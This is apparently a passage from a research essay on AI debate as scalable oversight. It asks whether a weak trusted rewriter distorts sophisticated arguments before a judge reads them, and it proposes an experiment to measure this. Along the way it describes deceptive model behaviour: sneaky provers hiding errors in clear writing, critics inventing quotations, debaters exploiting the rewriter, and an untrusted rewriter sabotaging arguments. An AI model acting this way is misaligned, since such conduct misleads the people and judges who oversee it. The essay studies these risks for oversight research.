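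The effects are smaller than in the model, though, where a rewriter that spoiled 30% of correct arguments and 5% of wrong ones lowered accuracy by 14 points. The same rewriter would lower accuracy by about 5 points with the figures for Opus 4.5 (0.30 × 18.5 − 0.05 × 11.8) and by about 3 with those for Gemini 3 Flash. Here, a judge with no explanation can still test a proposed grid against the examples, and no opponent is arguing for a different grid. The loss would probably be larger in a debate about something the judge can't test. These estimates also treat a spoiled explanation as a missing one, but a distorted explanation could do more damage than none.

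On the programming problems, the defence changed the rate of wrongful rejections by at most 3.5 points. A program states the solution in full, so the judge can examine it without an explanation. The judges also solved more of these problems on their own, 52% to 65%, whereas Opus 4.5 solved 29% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 13%.

This contrast fits the idea that explanations matter most for correct answers the judge couldn't have found. But comparing the two tasks is only a crude way to compare difficulty, because they differ in many other ways and involve different models. Elasky and colleagues didn't examine whether extra text changed the verdict mainly on the harder problems within each task.

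### Why judges reject them

The two kinds of error had different causes. When a judge accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle, it had nearly always adopted the solver's rule without testing it properly. Neutral rewriting wouldn't prevent this, since a faithful rewrite would keep the same rule. When a judge rejected a correct answer, it had usually done plenty of work but made a mistake in it.

In one case, the solver's program was correct and the critic did not object to it. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, still decided that the program would overwrite the wrong entry in a list whenever a certain index was −1, although the line just above ruled out that case. Elasky and colleagues had told the judge to build its own test of every solution, and they suspect that this instruction encouraged it to invent such errors.

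A weak rewriter could turn a mistake like this into a reasonable conclusion. Suppose the solver had described the program in words and the rewriter had left out the condition about −1, taking it for a minor detail. The restatement would then describe a program with a real fault, and a careful judge would be right to reject it.

A rewriter could also drop a step that protects an argument from an opponent's objections. In a debate published by Kenton and colleagues, the solver correctly found which values of a number make three logarithms a geometric sequence. It noted that its equation needed care if the first term was zero, and checked that case separately. The critic called this treatment contradictory. The judge reread the check, found it sound and sided with the solver. If a rewriter had dropped the check, the critic could have pointed to a real gap.

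As with overgeneralised summaries, this can damage only arguments that depend on conditions. None of these experiments measured how often it would happen.

### Paraphrasing one of the answers

A word limit or a missing explanation leaves the remaining text as the debater wrote it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) changed the wording to reduce model judges' bias toward their own answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their answers. Each then judged its own answer against another model's, with the passage available. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

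The researchers first replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became less likely to recognise the answer as their own and more likely to choose the correct rival answer. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the rival answer, to remove the difference in style altogether. But judges recognised their own answers more often and preferred them more strongly, even though those answers were wrong.

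Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with. If so, neutral rewriting could remove the judge's bias toward certain styles but increase its bias toward its own opinion. This would especially matter in debate, which people need most when the judge's first opinion is likely to be wrong. The problem might also be worse when the same model serves as rewriter and judge, as in this experiment, because both arguments are then in the judge's own style.

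Inaccurate paraphrasing could have produced the same result. In these cases, the model doing the paraphrasing had answered the question incorrectly and was restating the reasons for the correct answer. It did not paraphrase its own wrong answer, so any damage affected only the argument for the correct one. People who compared a sample of answers before and after the synonym swaps found them equal in quality, but those swaps changed only two words, and a full paraphrase changes far more.

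Mahbub and Feng also restyled judges' own programs and tested that they still behaved as before. Judges then became better at choosing a correct rival. This result is consistent with restyling being safe when it preserves meaning, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers changed the judge's answer rather than the rival's.

Of these experiments, the paraphrasing test comes closest to a weak rewriter restating a correct argument that it doesn't accept. But it involved no debate, and the questions tested reading comprehension, so few of the arguments would have been sophisticated. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the paraphrases lost meaning and whether the judges still preferred their own answers when the paraphrase was faithful.

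### Whether a rebuttal can restore a lost point

If a rewriter drops a step from an argument, the debater can restore it in the next round, provided the debater can see what the judge will read. The correct side can also win by attacking the wrong answer, which may only require pointing out one clear flaw, as with the cubic equation.

Kenton and colleagues found that adding a round in which the solver rebuts the critique can help a weak judge. They weakened their usual judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Training with this judge worked better with the rebuttal, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. In an early test with the stronger judge, they found no benefit from a rebuttal.

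In one of these debates, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a derivative. The solver restated the derivative, explained how its sign changes and pointed out that the critic had found no error. The weak judge accepted the solution. But many rebuttals contained capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic, so some of the gain may have come from rhetoric that a neutral rewriter would remove.

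Elasky and colleagues found much less benefit from later rounds. In the three pairings where the critic helped, removing everything after the critic's opening left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The later rounds did affect the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, but they led it to accept more correct answers and more wrong ones in almost equal numbers. Wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of cases, while wrongful acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

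In the same study, showing Opus 4.5 a critic's opening, with no defence from the solver, cut its wrongful rejections of correct puzzle answers from 21.0% to 0.8% of cases. The critic could help because it was free to agree with the solver. In a debate with assigned sides, the opponent has an incentive not to mention a good point that the rewriter has lost, so the debater who made the point has to restore it.

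The survival model can be used to calculate how reliable the repair has to be. With the rewriter that spoils 30% of correct arguments and 5% of wrong ones, the judge is right 65.8% of the time. Suppose each debater notices the damage and tries once to repair it.

| Share of repairs the rewriter also spoils | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65.8% |
| 70% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 72.9% |
| 30% | 75.7% |

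The judge is right 70% of the time without rewriting, so one attempt at repair is enough to match that accuracy if the rewriter preserves about three in ten of these rebuttals. This requirement is modest, so rebuttal is a strong answer to the worry about weak rewriters.

The rewriter may also spoil the debater's rebuttal. If it spoiled the original argument because it misunderstood a concept, it will probably misunderstand that concept again. The debater would then need to explain the point differently, and spelling out an expert's shortcut can take many extra steps. A slip such as a dropped condition is easier to repair, because the rewriter is not especially likely to drop the condition again.

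The judge can also be hard to persuade, even when a critic has the correct answer and writes its own arguments. Kenton and colleagues gave one critic access to the correct verdicts and trained it to convince the judge of them. It improved only slowly, although a critic trained just to classify solutions learned to do so reasonably well.

Rewriting also makes it harder to rebut a claim by pointing to what a debater actually wrote. Critics facing the weakened judge often made up quotations from the solver. In one of Elasky and colleagues' puzzles, a critic claimed that a correct answer had a 7 where it had a 6, and repeated the claim after the solver quoted the row again. A judge with the original texts can check both kinds of claim against them. If the judge has only restatements, even a genuine quotation may not match the restatement, so the judge can't tell whether the quotation was made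 up or the rewriter changed the wording.

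## Training stronger models to write for weaker readers

None of the experiments described so far gave a model any reason to write text that a weaker rewriter could restate, but training could. If the judge reads only restatements, a debater will lose more often when the rewriter restates its arguments badly. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common, should then favour arguments that the rewriter can restate. Training might therefore reduce the problem of weak rewriters even if nobody designs it to.

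### The incentive to write for the rewriter

In the survival model, the debater for the correct answer wins 65.8% of the time when the rewriter spoils 30% of its arguments and 5% of its opponent's. If it learned to write arguments that survive as often as its opponent's, it would win 78.3% of the time. The opponent could gain less than 1 point by improving its own writing, because nearly all its arguments already survive. Training should therefore mainly help whichever side has the sophisticated argument. When that side is wrong, the rewriter happens to help the judge by spoiling its arguments, and training would reduce accuracy from 82.1% to 78.3% by making more of them survive.

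Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, makes a similar argument about reasoning traces. Suppose a model is trained to continue from paraphrases of its own reasoning, written by a second model that doesn't change. If the reasoning drifts into language the second model can't follow, the paraphrases lose some of the content and the first model does worse, so training pushes it back towards language the second model understands. The finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned about as well from paraphrased traces as from originals doesn't test this, because nobody rewarded the model that wrote the traces for making them keep their content when paraphrased.

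The pressure to use wording that survives paraphrasing would probably be weaker in debate. When a model reads its own paraphrased reasoning, whatever the paraphraser lost directly hurts its performance. A debater is rewarded only for the judge's verdict, which also depends on the opponent and the judge's own mistakes, so training might need many debates to pick out the wording that survives. Training can still find what a reader rewards. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques for a judge that favoured length.

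### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on writing for a weaker reader. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

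In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on solutions whose correctness they knew, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned the most for solutions that the verifier scored highly and that were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the old ways of fooling the verifier stopped working and the prover had to find new ones.

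Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could follow the solutions by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily trained ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

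When training included the verifier, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. So the solutions stayed readable as the model improved, but its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

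This is good evidence that writing for a weak model can also help people, but the size of the capability gap mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check solutions. If so, the incentive to write clearly could fail when the gap is largest, which is also when a rewriter is likely to lose the most of the original argument.

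The verifier also had an easier job than a rewriter, since it produced only a score, and it kept learning from known answers. People would probably leave a trusted rewriter unchanged, because they would have to check it again after retraining, so the debaters would have to do all the adapting. These results are also averages over simple problems. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the classical theory behind such games requires a verifier to withstand every possible prover, which no training experiment can show.

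### Reducing the accuracy cost

Kirchner and colleagues thought the legibility tax might arise because the prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable proof.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model only for correctness and had another small model, the translator, rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier. The first model answered 57.0% of grade-school problems correctly on its own and 56.9% with the translator. A single model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this model couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. Debaters can normally reason in private before they write, so they should avoid most of the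 loss of accuracy even without a translator.

The quality of the translations is less clear. The translator gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, but it could do that while changing every step. Kim and Lee found that the text became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people found it easier to check. The translator also started from the same model as the solver, so it had no capability gap to overcome. A debater could use such a translator to simplify its argument, but a trusted rewriter would still have to restate the result.

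Writing for a weaker reader may even improve a model's reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller model finish it. They rewarded the first model when the smaller one reached the right answer, and gave it less reward for its own answer. The table compares this method with rewarding only the model's own answer.

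| Model and test | Own answer only | Smaller model's answer too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA (graduate science) | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The Qwen model improved on every test. The Llama model got worse at answering in one attempt, but did better when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers (63.4% against 59.8%). On MATH-500, the Qwen model scored 77.6% after training with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reader and 74.0% with a Llama reader twice that size. One comparison isn't enough to show why, but it may be easier to write for a reader with similar habits. If so, a rewriter from another developer could be harder to write for than its size suggests.

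### Language drift without a weaker reader

Most of this work assumes that training without a weaker reader makes text harder to follow, and the early unintelligible solutions support this assumption. Lee and colleagues also found that, late in ordinary training, a smaller model became worse at finishing the main model's reasoning, even though the main model's accuracy stayed stable.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) offers an explanation. It proves that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only the final answer, because any wording that leads to the right answer earns the same reward. Training a model to imitate fixed examples does limit drift, because the model must also match their wording. The paper measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a model gives very low probability to reasoning and answers that people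 would often write.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach. The proof doesn't show that good reasoning has to be unreadable, because the measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model could reason in perfect English and still drift without limit as it became ever more certain of the right answer, because it would give almost no probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes write. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift.

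They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate written solutions. Three other small models then read part of each reasoning trace, without the question, and tried to guess its final answer. Rewarding correct answers produced less readable traces than imitation for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen.

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma could solve very few and had to learn new behaviour. If this is right, drift will be worst on the hardest problems, where people would most want a debate. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained on one dataset, and imitation may have made the comparison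 traces unusually clear.

The drift also differed between copies of the same model. Copies of Llama or Gemma that started out identical and trained on the same problems were worse at following each other's traces after reward training than after imitation. An older version of a debater may therefore be poor at rewriting its arguments.

A debater's argument should drift less than its private reasoning because a judge has to read it, but some drift does reach finished text. Sullivan and Koller's example of "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which a translation tool turns into "Only owners can merge." A weak rewriter could probably handle that. Missing steps are a greater danger, and ordinary training seems to do little to prevent them. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether two reward models, which rate answers during training,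 gave higher scores to reasoning models whose traces helped weaker models more. On problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved, there was almost no correlation (−0.09 and −0.08).

### Clear writing and writing that wins

Rewarding a model for helping a weaker reader doesn't always produce a clear explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a teacher model both a question and its solution and asked it to explain how to get from one to the other. They rewarded explanations that raised the probability a student model assigned to the solution. The teacher could have earned this reward by repeating the solution, so they also penalized steps to which the student assigned a low probability given only the question and the explanation so far.

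Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three tests after training on this teacher's explanations, compared with 46.6% after training on edited reasoning from much larger models. Like a debater, the teacher starts with an answer and has to make a case for it. But, as with training on paraphrased traces, the students' success doesn't show that any particular explanation was correct.

Debate normally rewards only winning. Kirchner and colleagues tried a similar reward, training the prover to convince the verifier whether or not its solution was right. The verifier became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. In the main experiment, the sneaky prover increasingly surrounded its mistakes with sound steps, and contractors caught fewer of them. Both findings about people come from a pilot study with design flaws. If they hold, training debaters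 to write clearly will also teach the one defending a wrong answer to hide its errors in clear writing.

A debate has a protection that Kirchner and colleagues' game lacked, an opponent who can point out the mistake. Debaters might also learn to exploit the rewriter, for example by using phrases that it tends to restate too strongly.

### Correct arguments with no simple version

A debater can adapt only if the rewriter can preserve some version of its argument. Schulz describes a possible kind of "alien reasoning" based on concepts that people don't have. Reading it would be like reading a proof in an abstract area of mathematics without the training, and no simple translation would exist. Schulz expects this only in very capable models, but a weak rewriter could be just as unable to follow arguments that human experts understand.

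*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) considers a long proof that a computer has verified but nobody understands, not even the people who prompted the AI tool. It reports that AI tools have a mixed record at explaining proofs and often leave out the overview that would help a reader, though it predicts that they will improve considerably. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI-written proofs tend to prove results from scratch where a mathematician would cite a known theorem. That could help a rewriter that doesn't know the theorem, but it also gives the rewriter more steps to get wrong.

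*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes using a language model to restate a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion. A verifier checks only whether each conclusion follows from its premises, which is much easier than checking the whole proof at once. A rewriter could likewise restate an argument one module at a time, which would make a missing premise easier to notice.

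Expanding an argument into smaller steps helps only if the rewriter is much less likely to get each new step wrong. Suppose an expert argument has three steps and the rewriter preserves each 90% of the time, so the whole argument survives 73% of the time. If the debater expands each step into ten, the rewriter has to preserve each of the 30 new steps about 99% of the time to match that. This is realistic if the new steps are routine algebra, but much less so if each still depends on a concept that the rewriter lacks.

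Clear writing also can't make up for knowledge that the reader lacks. More helpful traces gave weak models no clear advantage in verifying graduate-level science. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to facts that the models lacked and couldn't work out from the trace. A rewriter can copy a fact without being able to verify it, but it may fail to identify which details matter.

When the real argument can't reach the judge, training will favour whatever arguments win without it. The debater may attack the wrong answer instead, which helps the judge if the objection is sound. It may also give a simpler but worse reason for the right answer. In the kidney-stone debate, the debater for A could stop explaining the mix of patients and say only that surgeons have more experience with open surgery. The judge might reach the right verdict, but for a reason that would support the older treatment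 even if it were worse.

The damage would be greater if debaters chose their own answers, as in Irving and colleagues' original version of debate. In the survival model, if the wrong side's argument survives 95% of the time and the correct side's survives less than about 38% of the time, the wrong side wins most debates. Training would then teach debaters to defend the wrong answer because it is easier to explain. Using the verdicts to train a separate solver, as in Kenton and colleagues' work, could cause a similar problem, since the solver would learn to prefer answers that are easy to defend.

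If debaters learn to avoid arguments that the rewriter can't restate, the rewriter could also look better than it is. Comparing the originals with its restatements would reveal few errors, even though it would still get the avoided arguments wrong.

### Adding a rewriter after training

Debaters can learn to write for the rewriter only if it is present during training. A rewriter added after training will receive arguments written for some other reader, perhaps a judge who could fill in missing steps. In that case, evidence from models that were not trained together, such as weak models failing to finish strong models' solutions, is a better guide to how well the rewriter will do.

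Some of the benefit might carry over from one weak reader to another. Roytburg and colleagues found that two small models largely agreed on which reasoning models wrote the most helpful traces (correlation 0.90), and stronger readers gave similar rankings. Solutions written for Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier also suited people. But Lee and colleagues' results with the Llama reader suggest that some readers are harder to train with. A capable debater might also adapt without further training if its instructions described the rewriter and it could see how its earlier arguments came out, though none of these studies tested that.

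Training with a weaker reader can take little extra computation. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model added about 7% to the computation needed for the same number of training steps. A rewriter of the same size would probably add more, because it has to restate both sides' arguments in full. Developers might also have to repeat some of the training whenever they replaced the rewriter.

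## An experiment to measure the sophistication penalty, and remedies to test in it

Training may teach debaters to write for a weak rewriter, but nobody has measured how much harm such a rewriter does. To measure it, researchers could collect debates on questions with known answers, show judges either the original arguments or rewritten ones, and count how often the correct side wins. It is harder to make sure that any difference in that rate comes from the sophistication of the arguments and not from something else about them.

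### Building the debates

Half the debates need a sophisticated case for the correct answer and a simple case for the wrong one, and the other half need the reverse. Without both types, researchers couldn't tell whether rewriting penalizes sophisticated arguments or makes judges less accurate in general.

The kidney-stone figures can be used for one debate of each type. In the original example, doctors gave B most of the easy cases, so A is better despite its lower total. Suppose instead that treatments were assigned at random, and that the two rows of the table separated patients whose swelling went down within a week from those whose swelling didn't. More of B's patients would then be in the easier group because B reduced swelling, which is part of how it worked. The totals would be the fair comparison, and B would be the better treatment. The debater for A could still argue that A did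 better in both groups and that B had more of the easy cases, but this argument, though as sophisticated as before, would now be wrong. Since the two debates share their numbers and most of their wording, a rewriter should damage them about equally.

Many subjects won't have such neat pairs, so researchers will have to classify the arguments in them by hand. Experts could list the steps in each argument, and non-specialists could try to restate and check it. None of the rewriters under test should help classify the arguments. If an argument counted as sophisticated because a rewriter had failed to restate it, the experiment would find lower fidelity for sophisticated arguments by definition.

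The debaters write each debate once, and every condition uses the same text. Elasky and colleagues likewise compared judges by rerunning only the judge on saved debates, so new arguments couldn't explain the difference. But this means debaters can't adapt to the rewriter, so the results apply best to a rewriter added after training.

The experiment also needs to account for speaking order. Liu and colleagues found that people were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of their four stories, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* had both debaters write each round at the same time, then swapped the order of the arguments, turning 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

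### Choosing rewriters and judges

The rewriters should range from a small model to a copy of the debaters. Nobody would rely on the copy in practice, but it shows how much meaning is lost in rewriting when there is no capability gap. If the penalty is 6 points with a weak rewriter and 2 with the copy, the gap accounts for about 4 of the 6 points. Researchers should also have each rewriter answer the debate questions on its own to measure the gap in each subject, because it will vary.

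Bad rewrites have to stay in the main analysis. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, shortened models' earlier reasoning partway through a task and compared how they finished. Of 72 partly completed runs, Hristov excluded nine because the rewrite failed a fidelity check and five because the model's actions failed another check. Those exclusions make sense for studying the effects of faithful rewrites, but here they would remove the damage that the experiment is meant to measure.

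The test needs both human and model judges. Most of the weaker models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* gained nothing from debate, and a judge that ignores the arguments will show no penalty even if rewriting makes them much worse. Judges should answer both before and after reading the debate, as in that study, to show whether the arguments affected them. A model can judge both versions of a debate in separate sessions, but people would remember the first version, so different people have to read the second.

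### Scoring fidelity separately

Researchers can directly measure how much meaning a rewrite loses by asking readers comprehension questions, which they answer from the rewritten text alone. A verdict can't show whether the rewriter lost meaning or the judge failed to use it. InfoLossQA's annotators wrote their questions after comparing the original with the rewrite. In this experiment, experts should write them from the original before seeing any rewrite, so that the questions don't target a particular rewriter's mistakes.

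For the kidney-stone argument, one question might be "Which treatment did better with small stones?", with the options "A", "B" and "the text doesn't say". Readers should choose "A" after a faithful restatement, "the text doesn't say" after the flattened version, and "B" after the misrendered version.

In the pilot studies for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), many written answers to such questions were too brief to score, and questions on long texts tested whether readers could find information rather than understand it. Readers with expertise could also answer from memory. Multiple-choice questions about one short argument at a time would avoid the first two problems. To correct for prior knowledge, some readers should answer without any text and others from the original. If readers score 40% with no text, 75% with the rewrite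 and 90% with the original, the rewrite has preserved 70% of the gain from reading the original (35 of 50 points).

Automatic similarity scores can't replace these questions. In *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), a program deleted words from grade-school mathematics problems and a model tried to reconstruct the originals. The reconstructions scored 0.936 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, but the model's responses to them agreed with its responses to the originals only 35.2% of the time.

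*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) offers a way to check rewrites step by step when the arguments are made of calculations. To test whether wordier reasoning helps models, Wang and Reid needed concise and wordy rewrites with the same content. They represent reasoning as a graph in which each node is a calculation and its result, such as 6 + 8 = 14, and links show which later calculations depend on it. Two texts are equivalent if they have the same calculations, results and dependencies. A missing node would show that the rewriter dropped a step, and a changed result or link would show that it misrendered the argument.

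Their automatic checker was less exact than this definition. It used other features besides the graph, including length, and was too strict with wordy text. In one set of rewritten grade-school problems, it accepted 28.8% of the concise rewrites and 12.9% of the wordy ones. A model judge, by contrast, was too lenient with wordy rewrites. Using both checks would help, particularly if restatements stay close to the original length.

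The automatic checker also works only on arithmetic. For other arguments, experts could draw the graph by hand and have models look for each step, but the models would need checking too. Two model judges agreed on 88.3% of rewrites of grade-school problems. On tasks without arithmetic, a different pair agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

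The experiment should score dropped steps and changed steps separately, because a changed step can be worse than having no argument. When Wang and Reid replaced a correct step with a wrong one in the reasoning for yes-or-no questions, models scored 9 to 34 points lower than with no reasoning.

### Separating the penalty from the general effect

The following invented results show why the two types of debate need separate analysis. Each percentage is the share of debates that the correct side wins.

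| Debates in which | Original arguments | Rewritten arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct case is sophisticated | 62% | 54% | −8 points |
| The correct case is simple | 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| Average | 71% | 69% | −2 points |

A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that rewriting costs 2 points of accuracy and is otherwise harmless. But it costs the correct side 8 points when its case is sophisticated. Let *g* be the general effect of rewriting on accuracy and *s* the sophistication penalty. The penalty hurts the correct side in the top row and helps it in the middle row, where the wrong side has the sophisticated case. So

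*g* − *s* = −8 and *g* + *s* = 4,

which gives *g* = −2 and *s* = 6. Rewriting lowers accuracy by 2 points in general and takes another 6 points of wins from whichever side has the sophisticated argument.

The calculation assumes that *g* and *s* are the same in both types of debate. Researchers could test this roughly with debates in which both cases are equally sophisticated. Rewriting should lower accuracy in those debates by about 2 points, and a very different result would mean that *g* and *s* aren't enough to describe what the rewriter does.

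The average also depends on the experiment's even mix of debates. If the correct case is sophisticated in a share *x* of debates, rewriting changes accuracy by 4 − 12*x* points, so it lowers accuracy when *x* is more than a third. The threshold in the survival model was about 74%, because that model includes an assumed general benefit from rewriting. Estimating the real share would require sampling the questions that people want to use debate for.

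### How many debates the test needs

The two changes in the table, +4 and −8, are 12 points apart, and the penalty is half of that gap. If each of the four groups contains *n* different debates, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.12²,

or about 425 per group and 1,700 in total. Liu and colleagues paid people $4.50 per debate, so 1,700 verdicts would cost $7,650 before bonuses and fees. Specialist judges would cost far more.

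This is a small sample for comparing two effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the difference between two effects has twice the standard error of the average effect and is often half as large. Here, though, the difference is six times as large as the average effect, because rewriting hurts the correct side in one type of debate and helps it in the other. Detecting the 2-point fall in the average would take about 3,800 debates per group.

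If rewriting lowered accuracy for both types of debate, the test would need many more debates. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* recommends different sample sizes depending on whether an effect reverses, disappears or only shrinks from one group to another. If rewriting lowered accuracy by 6 points where the correct case is sophisticated and 2 points where it is simple, the gap would be 4 points and each group would need about 4,000 debates.

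Having a model judge read both versions of each debate greatly reduces these numbers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired comparisons. If a judge's verdicts on the two versions correlate at 0.5, about 213 debates of each type are enough, a quarter of the number needed for independent groups.

However, several verdicts on the same debate aren't independent. If five people judge each debate and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, 425 verdicts carry only about as much information as 193 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can adjust standard errors for this.

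Two earlier studies had too few debates or judges to estimate some effects precisely. With 369 participants, Liu and colleagues detected the combined effect of four rhetorical styles but not the effect of any one style, though they estimated each at between 7 and 11 points. With 120 puzzles, Elasky and colleagues' estimates of how much debate helped had confidence intervals 17 to 20 points wide.

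### Length, subject and bad writing

A rewriter may shorten sophisticated arguments more than simple ones, and the difference in length may affect the judges' decisions. Soumik tested the same five model judges on pairs of answers in which the longer one added detail but no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B strongly preferred the longer answer (a bias score of 0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). So no single correction for length would suit every judge. It would be simpler to keep each restatement within 10% of the original's length, as Hristov did in one comparison.

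But a rewrite of the same length can still do harm. In that comparison, models finished 68 of 69 runs correctly with their original reasoning and 59 of 69 with a paraphrase of about the same length. Hristov's experiment couldn't determine why they did worse with the paraphrase.

The subject of the debates could also confound the results. If most of the sophisticated correct arguments come from mathematics and most of the simple ones from history, the penalty might only reflect the rewriter's weakness in mathematics. Paired debates like the two kidney-stone examples avoid this problem. Where such pairs aren't available, researchers should include both types of debate from each subject and compare results within subjects.

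Some sophisticated arguments are also badly written. A rewriter might lose their meaning because the sentences are tangled, even if it could easily restate the same ideas from a clearer draft. It might also improve the writing, which would hide a real penalty. Experts could prepare a clear and a clumsy version of each argument, simple or sophisticated, with the same steps in both. If the penalty appears only in the clumsy versions, the remedy would be better writing from the debaters, and a stronger rewriter might be unnecessary.

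### Testing remedies without losing the benefit

Researchers can test remedies by adding groups to the same experiment. Detecting a fall in the penalty from 6 points to 2 would take about 950 debates per group if the groups are independent.

A remedy can reduce the penalty just by rewriting less, since the penalty disappears if no arguments are rewritten. The experiment therefore also has to measure how strongly rhetoric still affects the judge. It could give one side a rhetorical boost, as Liu and colleagues did, and put the same boosted debates through each remedy to measure how much of the boost's effect remains.

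Showing that a remedy halves Liu and colleagues' 8.6-point effect would require about 2,600 human judges in each group, an estimate scaled up from their margin of error. It would be more practical to compare all the remedies with model judges, then test the best one or two with people.

### Using the strongest trusted model

The most obvious remedy is to have the strongest model that people can still trust do the rewriting. This narrows the capability gap without changing the debate. Wang and Reid found some evidence that a stronger writer produces more useful text. On grade-school problems, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points from its own wordier rewrites and 4.1 points from those of a much stronger model. However, the stronger model's rewrites tended to be longer, which may explain some of the difference.

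The case against a stronger rewriter is that stronger models are harder to trust and, as the overgeneralised summaries showed, not always more faithful. Testing rewriters of several strengths would show where the penalty levels off. If the penalty is already close to zero for a model well below the debaters' level, there is no reason to accept the risk of a stronger one.

### Editing by deletion only

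A rewriter that can only delete words can't introduce a new claim, and a simple program can check that everything left appears in the original in the same order. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) includes a suitable prompt, which instructs the model to remove redundant words without rewriting sentences, merging steps or deleting any part of the reasoning. The next prompt in that study also instructs the model to delete steps that are "logically flawed", which would be dangerous in a debate because a weak rewriter could remove a correct step that it didn't understand.

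Deletion can still change the meaning. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 news summaries made entirely of sentences or phrases from the source, and found that 30.3% could mislead a reader. One summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit of Everest. These summaries left out most of the source, so lighter editing should do less damage. But even a small cut can separate a number from its unit, or remove a "therefore" and leave the reader to guess how two claims are related (*Telegraph English*, 2026).

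Deletion also leaves much of the style in place. It can remove bold type, insults and padding, but it can't replace needless jargon in a sentence that the argument needs, so the two sides would still sound different. A stronger, less trusted model that could only delete could still sabotage an argument by removing a "not", and the program would accept the result.

### Passing difficult passages through

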